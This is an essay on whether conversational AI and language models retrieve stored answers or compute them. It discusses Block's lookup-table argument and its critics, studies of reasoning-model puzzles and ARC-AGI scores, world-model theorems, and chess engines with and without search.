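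Storing more sums doesn't gradually turn a table of answers into a method for adding. *Artificial Addition*, a parable on the forum LessWrong, imagines a world where people hope that a network will start really adding once it holds enough arithmetical facts. The experts there expect to wait at least a century for a calculator that adds as well as a twelve-year-old.

Some ways of shrinking a conversation table turn it into something more than a table. In an example of McDermott's, the judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. A pure table needs a separate branch for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name, although the branches are otherwise identical. A programmer can merge them by storing the name in a labelled slot and inserting it whenever a reply calls for it. This makes the table far smaller, but the machine now performs an operation on what the judge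 said. McDermott excludes such devices from the thought experiment, and he thinks anyone who adds them is doing AI research badly.

Block is more hopeful about shortcuts. He points out that people misread sentences, get bored and ramble, and suggests that a few trees combined with ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people. McDermott doubts it, since the scripted chatbots of his time were easy to expose. Even if the hybrid worked, it would differ from the machine in the original argument, and we would have to examine its tricks before concluding that it had no intelligence.

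### What follows from the size

In a seventeenth-century passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Test* entry quotes, Descartes calls reason "a universal instrument", whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each particular action. He thought that, for practical purposes, no machine could have enough of these arrangements to cope with everything that happens in life. Some of Block's critics accept that nobody could store enough responses, but conclude that a machine that does cope with everything must be doing something other than retrieving them.

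Daniel Dennett, commenting on an early version of Block's paper in 1978, proposed defining intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies without an exponential explosion, in which each extra step multiplies the resources the system needs. The tape machine does not meet this condition.

Block answers that Dennett has conceded the main point, because the new condition concerns what goes on inside the system. He adds that the condition is unclear. If a system only has to postpone the explosion, a compact version of the table might postpone it long enough to pass a reasonable test. If a system has to avoid the explosion altogether, people may fail too, since our brains may also only postpone it.

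Block also describes a machine that Dennett's condition does not rule out. It predicts what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. Its storage doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, yet Block thinks it is computing trajectories, not doing philosophy. This is the weakest part of his case. He admits that his argument for it is incomplete, and according to Shieber, he later agreed that a similar claim, about a machine that simulates a person's psychology, goes too far.

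Shieber takes a different approach from Dennett's. He grants that the machine is conceivable and asks what a conversation can establish about a machine that has to fit inside the universe. He reports that, on current physics, the universe can hold about 10^120 bits of information. English carries roughly one bit per character, so each character about doubles the number of conversations that the table must cover, and that number reaches 10^120 after 400 characters, or about 80 words. Shieber does his main calculation with a deliberately inflated capacity of 10^200 bits, and the table still exceeds it after about 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. If the true capacity were 10^1200 bits, a four-minute conversation would be enough to exceed it. In a later blog post, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), he lowers the limit for any memorising machine to a few seconds.

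Block suggested that matter in some region might be infinitely divisible, which would make it physically possible to fit the tapes into a space the size of a head, with electron-sized creatures to do the recording. Shieber replies that the limit of 10^120 bits holds however finely matter divides.

A table that is too small might still happen to contain the conversations that a judge tries. Shieber treats this as a sampling problem. Suppose a machine can handle at most half of all possible conversations. The probability that it handles three quarters of 100 randomly chosen ones is below about 1 in 500. With 1,000 conversations, the probability falls below about 1 in 10^27. Passing the test doesn't logically prove that the machine has a general capacity, but it makes luck a very unlikely explanation.

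The calculation depends on choosing conversations at random, but judges ask about the weather, the family and last night's football. A table stocked with likely exchanges could do far better against such a judge than its tiny share of all possible conversations suggests. Shieber sees a related danger in staged demonstrations, where someone picks questions that the machine is prepared for. He says a transcript can convince only the person who asked the questions, because a bystander doesn't know how they were chosen. His argument is strongest when the judge deliberately asks questions whose answers nobody would have thought to store.

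Block and Shieber can both be right. Block attacks a definition, which fails if even one conceivable machine is an exception, however large the machine. He argues that the machine would still be an exception if the definition were offered as a law of psychology, because it could break the laws of physics without breaking the laws of human psychology. Shieber asks what to believe about a machine that somebody might build. He makes a good case that broad competence in a machine of physically possible size is strong evidence that it computes its answers.

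A system can compute an answer without planning or reasoning, and Shieber says other arguments against Turing's test may still succeed. In *On Our Best Behaviour*, Levesque (2014) is concerned with systems that use simple tricks to imitate the behaviour well, which are a more likely rival than the giant table. He thinks researchers should study what the behaviour depends on and not be satisfied with an imitation.

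### Who did the reasoning

Many people who reject the tape machine do so because somebody else did its thinking. Block encourages this view when he compares the machine to a two-way radio, which gives sensible answers only because there is a person at the other end. The one difference he sees is that the person at the other end of a radio hears the questions, while the programmers finished their work before the judge arrived.

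McDermott doesn't think the delay between writing a reply and sending it matters. He first imagines an actor in another room typing Aunt Bertha's replies. The judge is plainly talking to a person. He then imagines a vast crowd of actors who record a reply to every message the judge might send next, and a machine that plays back the right one. The judge is still talking to actors, with a short delay. The crowd could work two messages ahead, then three, and eventually record replies for the whole hour in advance. McDermott finds no point at which the judge stops talking to the actors, so he concludes that a table made this way cannot serve as an example of a mindless machine that converses well.

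In a footnote, though, Block says that the machine would be just as unintelligent if the table had arisen by a cosmic accident. In that case nobody would have done any thinking, but the machine would still only be matching strings. His considered view is therefore that the processing is too simple to count as intelligent, however the table was filled.

McDermott tests that view with a table that can be built without actors. Suppose a program accurately models a person like Aunt Bertha. It repeatedly reads a message, works out a reply from the information in its memory, and updates that memory. A compiler, the software that turns a program into a faster equivalent, could in principle replace the instruction to read a message with a separate branch for every possible message. Each branch has only one message to answer, so the compiler can work out the reply in advance and leave an instruction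 to print it. It then does the same for the second message in each branch, and continues until it has covered the full hour of conversation. The result is a list of conditions and replies, which is Block's table. The name of Aunt Bertha's husband was one fact in the program's memory and is now spread across an astronomical number of ready-made replies.

The program gives the same replies at every stage. McDermott asks when, if it was intelligent at the start, it stopped being intelligent. He thinks there is no plausible answer, and that a table with this history could be as intelligent as the program it came from, though with a shorter life.

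The lack of a sharp boundary is weaker evidence than McDermott suggests, since many real differences arise by small steps. Each round of compiling leaves the machine with less to do during the conversation, until it only matches strings. Also, to work out a reply in advance, the compiler has to carry out the program's own steps for producing that reply, in every branch. McDermott calls these transformations mindless, but if the program thinks when it runs, it presumably also thinks when a compiler runs it. The model of Aunt Bertha would then have gone through every possible interview before the test began, and the table would be a recording of its thoughts, as it was with the actors.

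Reasoning done in advance can still count as one's own. A chess player who analyses an opening at home and plays it from memory the next day has reasoned about it. She did the analysis herself, and she can analyse again when her opponent plays something unexpected. A player who learned the same moves from a book may match her until then. Similarly, Block says that if designers equip a machine with ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it then shows is its own rather than theirs, just as ours is our own despite our parents' efforts.

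Whether to credit the reasoning to the table therefore depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. A system that includes the compiler and the program reasoned earlier, while the finished tape alone never did. The choice is mostly a matter of definition, but it has a practical consequence, because the tape runs out after an hour and the original program can continue from wherever the conversation has got to. Block points out that people run out eventually too, and that nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years, but this doesn't remove the difference between the program and the tape.

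A description of a system is also easy to mistake for its mechanism. McDermott points out that any digital computer that runs for an hour can pass through only a finite number of states, so one could draw all its possible histories as a tree like Block's. This is as true of a program that models a whole mind as it is of the tape. Even in a tree with 10^17,500 entries, fewer than 60,000 bits, or about seven kilobytes, are enough to record the current position. The important difference is whether the machine fetches the next step or calculates it, and the tree doesn't show which it does.

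Block's readers know that his machine looks up its answers because he tells them. Chess programmers know the same about the complete tables they have compiled for endgames with few pieces. Nobody wrote the contents of a large language model in this way, so a critic who says that it only retrieves answers needs evidence from the model itself. Block's thought experiment shows that good conversation does not by definition involve reasoning, but it can't show how a language model produces its answers.

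## Two readings of large language models: retrieval or computation

Chollet thinks a language model is a kind of database, though a more complex one than Block's tape. In his view, training leaves the model with millions of small programs for handling text, and a prompt is an address that selects which ones to run. In his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, he imagines asking a model how to sort a list in Python and telling it to answer like a pirate. The model retrieves some knowledge about sorting, then retrieves a program that changes the style and applies it to that knowledge.

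Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, calls the way large language models produce text approximate retrieval. Unlike an ordinary database, which returns exactly what someone put in, a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word. It may therefore produce text that nobody wrote, or garble an answer that appeared many times in its training data.

### What a template adds to a table

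In the 2024 interview *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel read Chollet a problem from a standard test of school arithmetic. A class has 30 students. One-fifth are 12 years old, one-third are 13 and one-tenth are 11. How many are some other age? The answer is 30 − 6 − 10 − 3, or 11. A lookup table would need an entry for this particular class. A template holds only the steps of multiplying the total by each fraction and subtracting the results from the total, so it works just as well for a class of 60 with different fractions.

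Chollet told Patel that models do well on such tests by fetching the right template and filling in the numbers. He didn't mind if people called this reasoning. But he contrasted it with an ability he thought was much harder, building a new program from pieces of old ones when no stored program fits the problem.

Running a template takes some computation, such as filling the labelled slot that lets a conversation table handle both Pradeep and Fred. Both sides therefore agree that language models compute something, but they disagree about whether a model can put together a procedure that its training did not supply.

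Chollet also says that the store is "interpolative", meaning that a model can use programs that lie between the ones it learned. A prompt that asks for a buccaneer instead of a pirate leads to a nearby place in the store and produces a similar answer. This allows models to handle small variations, which he calls local generalisation. Interpolation would not help with a problem unlike anything in the training data.

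If the template view is right, then a model, unlike a plain table, should succeed on familiar types of problem with new numbers. It should still fail on new types, even very easy ones. One of Chollet's examples comes from the months after ChatGPT's release. When people asked it whether 10 kilos of steel or one kilo of feathers was heavier, it answered that they weighed the same, which is the right answer to the well-known trick question in which both weights are one kilo.

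He also says that the stored programs are often inexact. In his textbook, he writes that leading models add numbers with about 70% accuracy without a calculator or code, and that they do better when the digits are common ones. Someone following Levesque's one-page instructions for addition would have no more trouble with rare digits than with common ones.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested altered problems more systematically in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), turning questions from the same arithmetic test into templates and generating new versions with different names and numbers. Accuracy fell when they changed only the numbers. It fell much further when they added a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't, such as a remark that five of the kiwis picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy dropped by about 65 percentage points for the worst-affected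 model and by 17.5 for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

We would expect the kiwi result from a model that matches words like "smaller" to a subtraction template. The drop in accuracy when only the numbers change is harder to explain with templates, because a template should work with any numbers. It suggests that the models had partly memorised particular questions, or that their templates were unreliable. The models tested were from 2024, and the much smaller loss for o1-preview was an early sign that reasoning models would behave differently.

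### Disks, boats and the limits of a long answer

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published a well-known test of reasoning models, *The Illusion of Thinking*, in June 2025. They wanted problems whose difficulty they could control, because they suspected that published mathematics problems had leaked into training data. Models had done worse on the 2025 edition of an American mathematics competition than on the 2024 edition, although people had done better on the newer one.

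The study used four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two were swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

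On the easiest versions of the puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on harder versions, even when the ordinary models were given the same amount of computation. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, both kinds of model scored close to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles neared that size, reasoning models also began to write less before answering, although they were well below their output limit.

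Lawsen (2025) objected that the test measured the wrong thing in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, but the Apple researchers included such cases and scored them as failures. For the Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen argued that models were cutting their answers short because the full list of moves was so long. When he asked instead for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models succeeded almost every time. He said he had run too few trials for firm conclusions.

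The objection about River Crossing is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases in a revised version. They pointed out that the models had mostly failed with three or more pairs, although the three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves.

Answer length explains less of the Tower of Hanoi result. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens (words or parts of words) per move, the 255 moves for eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, and the models had up to 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the first illegal move typically came after about 40 moves. A model that had only stopped early would have produced a correct but incomplete list.

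Occasional errors could still produce much of the collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle. It would then solve five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28%, eight disks 8%, and ten disks almost never. But this can't be the whole explanation either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve, whereas a constant error rate would produce runs of similar length in both.

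Lawsen's program test is also weaker evidence for reasoning than it looks. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model could retrieve the program from its training data. The failures are harder to explain as retrieval, because the models presumably had the right template and still made mistakes carrying it out. The models failed at about the same point even when Shojaee and colleagues gave them the algorithm in the prompt, so the failures weren't due to the lack of a stored solution.

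Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time and gave the model the current position before each request, so it never had to write a long answer. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns struggled from four disks onwards, usually making legal moves back and forth.

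The results on River Crossing were very different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases, the model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four people, which required up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With a boat for four, one pair can ferry each of the others across and come back. No such simple routine exists for five pairs and a boat for three, and most sequences of moves end in a forbidden combination.

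The Apple results show that the reasoning models of early 2025 made errors in long mechanical procedures and had trouble with short puzzles that left few safe moves, but they don't show that reasoning models cannot reason. The trouble with short puzzles matters more here, because the solver must compare several sequences of moves before choosing a move.

### The case for computation

People who think that language models compute their answers start with the number of possible questions. Chollet's own discussion of addition is an example. He says that a network trained on a few hundred thousand sums of four-digit numbers becomes very accurate, though not perfect. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so the training data covers less than 1% of them. To get nearly all the others right, the network must have learned some way of combining digits. Chollet calls this interpolation,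 and he may be right that it isn't the method children learn at school, but it is still a procedure that works on inputs outside the training data.

The computation reading is more plausible still for models that write a chain of thought, because a long chain can support much longer calculations than the network could complete in one forward pass. A network with 100 layers can carry out at most 100 steps in sequence per pass. Unless there is a shortcut, it cannot follow a trail of 500 cross-references in a single pass if each entry gives only the number of the next. But if it writes down each number as it finds it, the number becomes part of the input to the next pass, and the model can continue from there.

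Someone who favours retrieval can reply that a model may be reciting a familiar worked solution line by line, in which case the extra text adds no reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues' comparison counts against this as a general explanation, because reasoning models did better than non-reasoning models on medium-sized puzzles when both had the same budget. Some chains also seem to contain real corrections. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) quotes one in which Claude Opus 4.5 found that its solution broke one of the puzzle's conditions and looked for another arrangement. Such text is only indirect evidence, since a model can write "I need to re-examine" without doing anything useful next.

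Two much smaller systems use computation and very little stored knowledge to solve some of Chollet's ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 adjustable numbers, which start at random values. It trains for about 20 minutes on only the puzzle it is solving, then gives one answer. It solved 20% of the evaluation set for the first version of ARC. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, repeatedly revises its own answer with a network of seven million numbers, and it reached 45%. These results show that a system can solve some of the puzzles without a large library of templates, but they don't show how language models work, because neither system is a language model.

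### What a capable agent must contain

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) offer a mathematical argument that seems to favour the computation reading. They prove that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This model gives the approximate probability that taking action a in state s will lead to state s′, for each s, a and s′.

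The proof shows how to extract these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot can flip a switch that lights a lamp 73% of the time, and an observer wants to discover that number. The observer gives the robot a goal it can satisfy in two ways. It can press a red button and then have the lamp light at most k times in ten flips of the switch, or press a blue button and then have the lamp light more than k times in ten flips.

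The robot should press the button for the likelier result. If k is 6, the probability that the lamp lights at most six times is only 27%, so the robot should press blue. If k is 7, the probability of at most seven times is 53%, so it should press red. The observer sees the robot change buttons between 6 and 7 and concludes that the lamp lights about seven times in ten. The robot's choices therefore reveal what it knows about the switch, even though it never states a probability. With 100 flips, it would change at 73, which gives a more precise estimate.

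Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate, δ. An agent with a δ of 0.1 achieves each goal with at least 90% of the probability that the best possible agent would have. If n is the number of sub-goals that it can handle in sequence, and p is the true probability, then the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the lamp and a δ of 0.1, this limit is 0.21 when n is 11, 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.02 when n is 1,001. Agents that succeed at longer goals must therefore have more accurate models. The result doesn't apply to an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can achieve its goals perfectly while its choices give no information about the probabilities.

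The theorem doesn't settle the dispute about retrieval, because the observer sees only the robot's choices. The same method would extract the same probabilities from a giant table that paired every goal and situation with the best action. In that sense the table contains a world model too. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

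The theorem supports the computation reading only when combined with a size argument like Shieber's. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) points out that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with n. No physical table could list them all for large n, so an agent that could achieve them would have to work out its actions from something more compact.

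### Does the theorem apply to a language model?

Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can see the environment's full state and get from any state to any other. They also assume the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A language model working as an assistant meets few of these conditions. It can't see what the user is thinking, the websites it visits change, and if it deletes the only copy of a file, it can't get back to the earlier state. Most models also generate their words partly at random.

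Cifuentes shows that two of these conditions are unnecessary. His version covers agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half, and environments that the agent can only partly observe. It also requires the agent to be competent at far fewer goals, although their number still grows exponentially with n.

A more serious problem is that the agent must meet the limit on failures for every goal in the set that the proof uses. If a model completes almost every kind of long task but always fails at one in the set, its δ is 1 and the theorem provides no guarantee. Language models are uneven in this way, as the Apple puzzles showed.

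Richens and colleagues tried their method on agents that broke this condition, in a random artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but as long as they did well on average, the method still recovered a fairly accurate model. That is encouraging, though this environment is much simpler than the ones in which people use language models.

*World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that no agent can be competent at everything in a world much larger than itself. If so, the theorem supports only a partial world model, accurate where the agent has to perform well and perhaps absent elsewhere. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) similarly describes agents built from language models as having parts of a world model spread over the prompt, the network, its tools and the surrounding software. Some of the knowledge may therefore be outside the language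 model.

The theorem is best read as a conditional. If a language model can reliably achieve long and varied goals, then its policy must contain information about how its environment works. Experiments are needed to show whether it can achieve such goals.

### Chollet changes his assessment

Each ARC puzzle shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids, and one rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules need only basic knowledge, such as counting and symmetry, and every puzzle has a different one, so nobody can prepare the answers. Chollet saw the low scores of language models on these puzzles as the best evidence for his view. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o reached only 5% in 2024.

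In the 2024 interview, Patel asked Chollet what he would conclude if the largest language model scored 80% a year later. Chollet doubted this would happen, but said that if it did, he would want to know how, because a model trained on millions of similar puzzles could still be relying on memory. He said he would change his mind about language models if he saw many cases of them adapting to tasks that were truly new to them.

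About six months later, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He still thought that older models worked by "memorize, fetch, apply", but he believed that o3 searched through possible chains of thought until it found one that solved the puzzle, probably with another model judging how promising each chain was. He compared this with the way AlphaZero, a chess and Go program from Google DeepMind, searches through possible moves.

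Chollet said that this account of o3 was speculation, and people at OpenAI gave a simpler one. Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* reports that the OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese described o1 as "just an LLM trained with RL" and wrote that o3 took the same approach further. LLM stands for large language model, and RL for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. On McAleese's account, o3 needed no separate search program.

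At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran o3 six times on each puzzle in the cheaper setting and 1,024 times in the expensive one. The 100 hidden puzzles took 33.5 million tokens in the first setting and 5.7 billion in the second, or about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both. The expensive setting therefore used more attempts, but they were no longer on average. These figures are consistent with o3 writing one long chain of thought per attempt, with some method of choosing among the finished answers, though they don't rule out a more elaborate search within each attempt.

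The disagreement is partly about where the search happens. If a model writes out one approach, detects that it fails, and tries another before answering, it is searching in the ordinary sense of comparing alternatives, even though it produces a single stream of text. So o3 could both search, as Chollet says, and be only a language model, as McAleese says. In that case, Chollet's earlier claim that language models can't adapt to new tasks without outside help was too strong.

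The score also needs a qualification because OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The hidden puzzles followed different rules, but o3 had at least learned what an ARC puzzle is like.

### The second ARC test

Chollet and his colleagues had already been working on a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, which they released in early 2025. They gave each puzzle to between two and ten members of the public and kept only those that at least two people solved. Chollet expected o3 to score below 30%. In May 2025, he and his colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that the version OpenAI eventually released, which differed from the one tested earlier, scored 3.0%. Scores on the new puzzles then rose quickly.

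| System | Date | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| Winner of the ARC Prize contest | November 2025 | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with added refinement software | Late 2025 | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% |

The last figure comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's *GPT-5.6 Series*. The contest winner had to solve a separate set of hidden puzzles on a very small budget, so its score isn't directly comparable with the others.

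A defender of the retrieval reading would attribute the rise to what the models had learned in training. Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the performance of reasoning models still depended on how well their training data covered the subject. They thought this had produced a new kind of overfitting, even on tests with hidden questions. The format of ARC has been public since 2019, and anyone can generate more puzzles like the published ones, as the team that won the 2025 contest did on a large scale. If a company trains a model on enough of these, a hidden puzzle may be close to something the model has already seen.

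On the computation reading, models improved because they learned to use long chains of thought to propose rules, check them against the examples and correct their mistakes. The two results for Gemini 3 Pro support this. The company Poetiq wrote software that makes the model try a solution, examine the result and try again. This raised the score from 31% to 54% and the price per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. The model's stored knowledge did not change, so the improvement must have come from the extra work on each puzzle.

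Chollet and colleagues accept that this kind of refinement works, but say that the underlying model still needs enough knowledge of the subject. They also acknowledge that reasoning models have shown some "fluid intelligence", the ability to deal with new problems. This leaves much less to disagree about, since few people on either side would now say that a reasoning model only fetches a finished program. It is still unclear how far such a model can go beyond the programs it has, and we can't tell from the rise in scores while the companies keep their training data private.

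### Where the predictions differ

The two readings predict different results in several kinds of test, including chess. Researchers can train a network to choose a chess move in one forward pass, without a search program. If the network retrieves moves that worked in similar positions, it should play well in ordinary games and badly in positions where the natural-looking move loses to an unusual reply. If it has learned to calculate, it should also choose good moves in many of those positions.

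Researchers can also look inside such a network for evidence that it computes consequences. If it does, it should contain information about later moves in the line it is about to play, and interfering with that information should change the move it chooses now. A network that only matches patterns would not need this information. Finding it would show that the network looks ahead, but not that it compares several lines, as a search does.

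A simple test for language models is to replace the words in a planning problem with meaningless strings while keeping its logic the same. A template that the model finds through familiar words should then be much harder to retrieve, but a general method of planning should still work, perhaps more slowly.

The two readings also lead to different predictions about settings with no stated rules or even a stated goal, such as the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. A model that relies on stored programs is likely to treat such a game as a familiar one, and to keep doing so after the results show that this is wrong. A model that can build a new program should try actions to learn what they do, and change its plan when the results differ from what it predicted.

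## How well chess programs play with and without search

A strong chess program looks up the result of positions with few pieces, searches the others by generating and comparing lines of play, and uses a neural network to estimate who is winning at the end of each line. Programmers can switch off one of these parts and measure how much worse the program plays, which is much harder to do with a rat or a person.

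### Endgame tables

An endgame table gives the result of perfect play from every position that a particular set of pieces can form. Programmers build these tables by working backwards from checkmate, according to *Op1*, an announcement from the free chess website Lichess.

The table for king and rook against king, for example, starts as a list of every arrangement of the three pieces with either side to move. The program marks each checkmate as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats these two steps, recording how far each position is from the end, until a pass adds nothing new. The positions still unmarked are draws. If a move captures a piece, the program takes the result from a table with fewer pieces,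 so programmers have to finish those tables first.

The seven-piece Syzygy tablebase is a lookup table in the strict sense, like Block's tape, except that somebody has built it. According to revoof, in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, there are 423,836,835,667,331 different positions with seven pieces, counting the kings. The files take up 18.4 terabytes, or only about 0.35 bits per position, because predictable results compress well. The longest win takes 1,034 half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player) before White can make a winning capture. A program with the table plays all these positions perfectly without looking ahead.

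With eight pieces there are about 3.8 × 10^16 positions, nearly 100 times as many as with seven, and nobody has a complete set of solutions. Marc Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas have put a partial set online with Lichess. It takes up 63 tebibytes and covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's path on the same file. Neither pawn can reach the far side and become a new piece until there is a capture, so the builders don't first have to solve all the eight-piece endings that such promotions would produce. The partial set contains 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but about half of those that occur in real games.

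In May 2026 Ronald de Man, who wrote the original program for building the seven-piece endgame tables, posted *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* under the name syzygy. The post describes a program that could in principle build eight-piece tables on ordinary hardware, though he had not yet written the version for endings with two or more pawns. He reported finishing two tables, one of them for the unlikely ending of a king and six knights against a lone king. He estimated that the full set would take up 1.5 to 2 petabytes and thought it would not exist soon, if ever.

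A game starts with 32 pieces, so a program can't look up most of its moves. It can use endgame tables during a search, by fetching the result when a line of play gets down to seven pieces. This seems to matter surprisingly little, so most of the program's strength must come from elsewhere. Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated 100 points above an opponent expects to score about 64%, and a 400-point lead gives about 91%. In the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion*, a user reported 50,000 fast games between two copies of the same program. The copy without six-piece tables was 1.26 points weaker, with a margin of error of 1.46.

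### Two ways to search

That program was Stockfish, the strongest chess engine. It assumes that both sides make their best moves, as in the opponent's row of the Left/Right game, and it saves time by skipping lines of play that can't affect its choice. In that game, it would first work out that Left is worth 3. If it then found that the opponent could hold Right to 0, it would skip Right's other outcome, which could no longer make Right better than Left.

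If every position has 30 legal moves, four half-moves lead to 810,000 final positions. With this pruning, a program that always tried the best move first would have to examine only 1,799 of them. A program doesn't know the best move in advance, but good guesses about which moves to try first achieve part of this reduction.

At the end of each line it searches, Stockfish uses a small, fast neural network to estimate who is winning. Its developers trained this network on the estimates of an earlier version. Stockfish also stores results from positions it has already searched. So Stockfish, the standard example of a searching program, also retrieves a good deal.

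Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, examines far fewer positions and chooses them more carefully. Monroe and Chalmers, who train networks for Leela, explain in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) that the program's network is large and outputs both a value for the position and a policy, whose probabilities for the legal moves guide the search.

Leela uses Monte Carlo tree search, which *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes as a cycle of selecting moves, evaluating a position and passing the value back. Each cycle, or simulation, starts at the current position and follows moves that have done well on average, or that the network gives a high probability but the program has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the average of every move that led there.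 Suppose the network gives a high probability to a capture with the queen, so the early simulations try it. If they find a reply that traps the queen, the average for the capture falls, and later simulations try other moves. After a few hundred simulations, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

### A network trained on Stockfish's answers

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well a program can play chess with only the network. The paper first appeared as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. "Amortised planning" means that a network learns from the results of earlier searches so that it can later give a good answer without searching.

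The researchers took 10 million games played by people on Lichess and extracted about 530 million different positions. They gave Stockfish 16 a twentieth of a second per legal move in each position to estimate the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion move values, which would have taken one processor about 24 years to compute.

They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict these values. It has 270 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. The network takes a description of the position and one legal move. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins, and the network learned to give a probability for each bin. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest average value.

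Ye and colleagues count this kind of comparison as a search of depth one. Ruoss and colleagues say their program uses no explicit search, which is also reasonable because the program never generates the opponent's reply. If it takes later moves into account, it must do so inside the network.

The largest network solved 95.4% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, where a puzzle counted as solved only if every move of the solution was right. In blitz games on Lichess, in which each player has only a few minutes, it reached a rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues describe the rating against people as grandmaster level.

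### Why the two ratings differ

Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap of almost 600 points. People usually resign when they are losing badly, while programs play on, so the network can still spoil a won game. Few people on Lichess play against programs, so the two groups of players may have ratings on different scales. Other programs also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more reliably than people do.

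Different rating scales probably explain part of the difference in ratings. Stockfish, given the same thinking time as when it produced the training values, was rated 2713 in games mostly against programs. If that rating were comparable with the network's 2895, the network would be much stronger than Stockfish. But when Ruoss and colleagues ran their own tournament between the programs, Stockfish finished 412 points ahead of the network.

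Chess masters who studied the network's games found that it played aggressively, often giving up pieces for a long-term advantage. This worked well against people, but in most of its losses to chess programs the masters could point to a single tactical blunder that the opponent exploited. In one game it captured a pawn with its bishop and lost the bishop to a simple pawn advance.

Puzzle scores can overstate how well a program plays full games, because a puzzle lasts only a few moves and a game may require 40 sound moves in a row. A player that blunders on average once in 100 moves will blunder in about a third of 40-move games.

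Ruoss and colleagues also describe a problem with draws by repetition. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network is given only the current position and can't tell how often it has occurred. They therefore added a check that treats any move producing a position for the third time as a draw. This stops the program from blundering into a draw on its next move, but the program still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into one.

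The other failure occurs when the network is winning easily. Several moves may fall into the top bin, including one that forces checkmate in three moves and another that takes five. The program keeps no record of the plan it was following, so it may switch from one winning plan to another on the next move, and sometimes it fails to win. Endgame tables avoid this problem by storing the distance to the next decisive step as well as the result, so a program that always reduces the distance makes progress without a plan.

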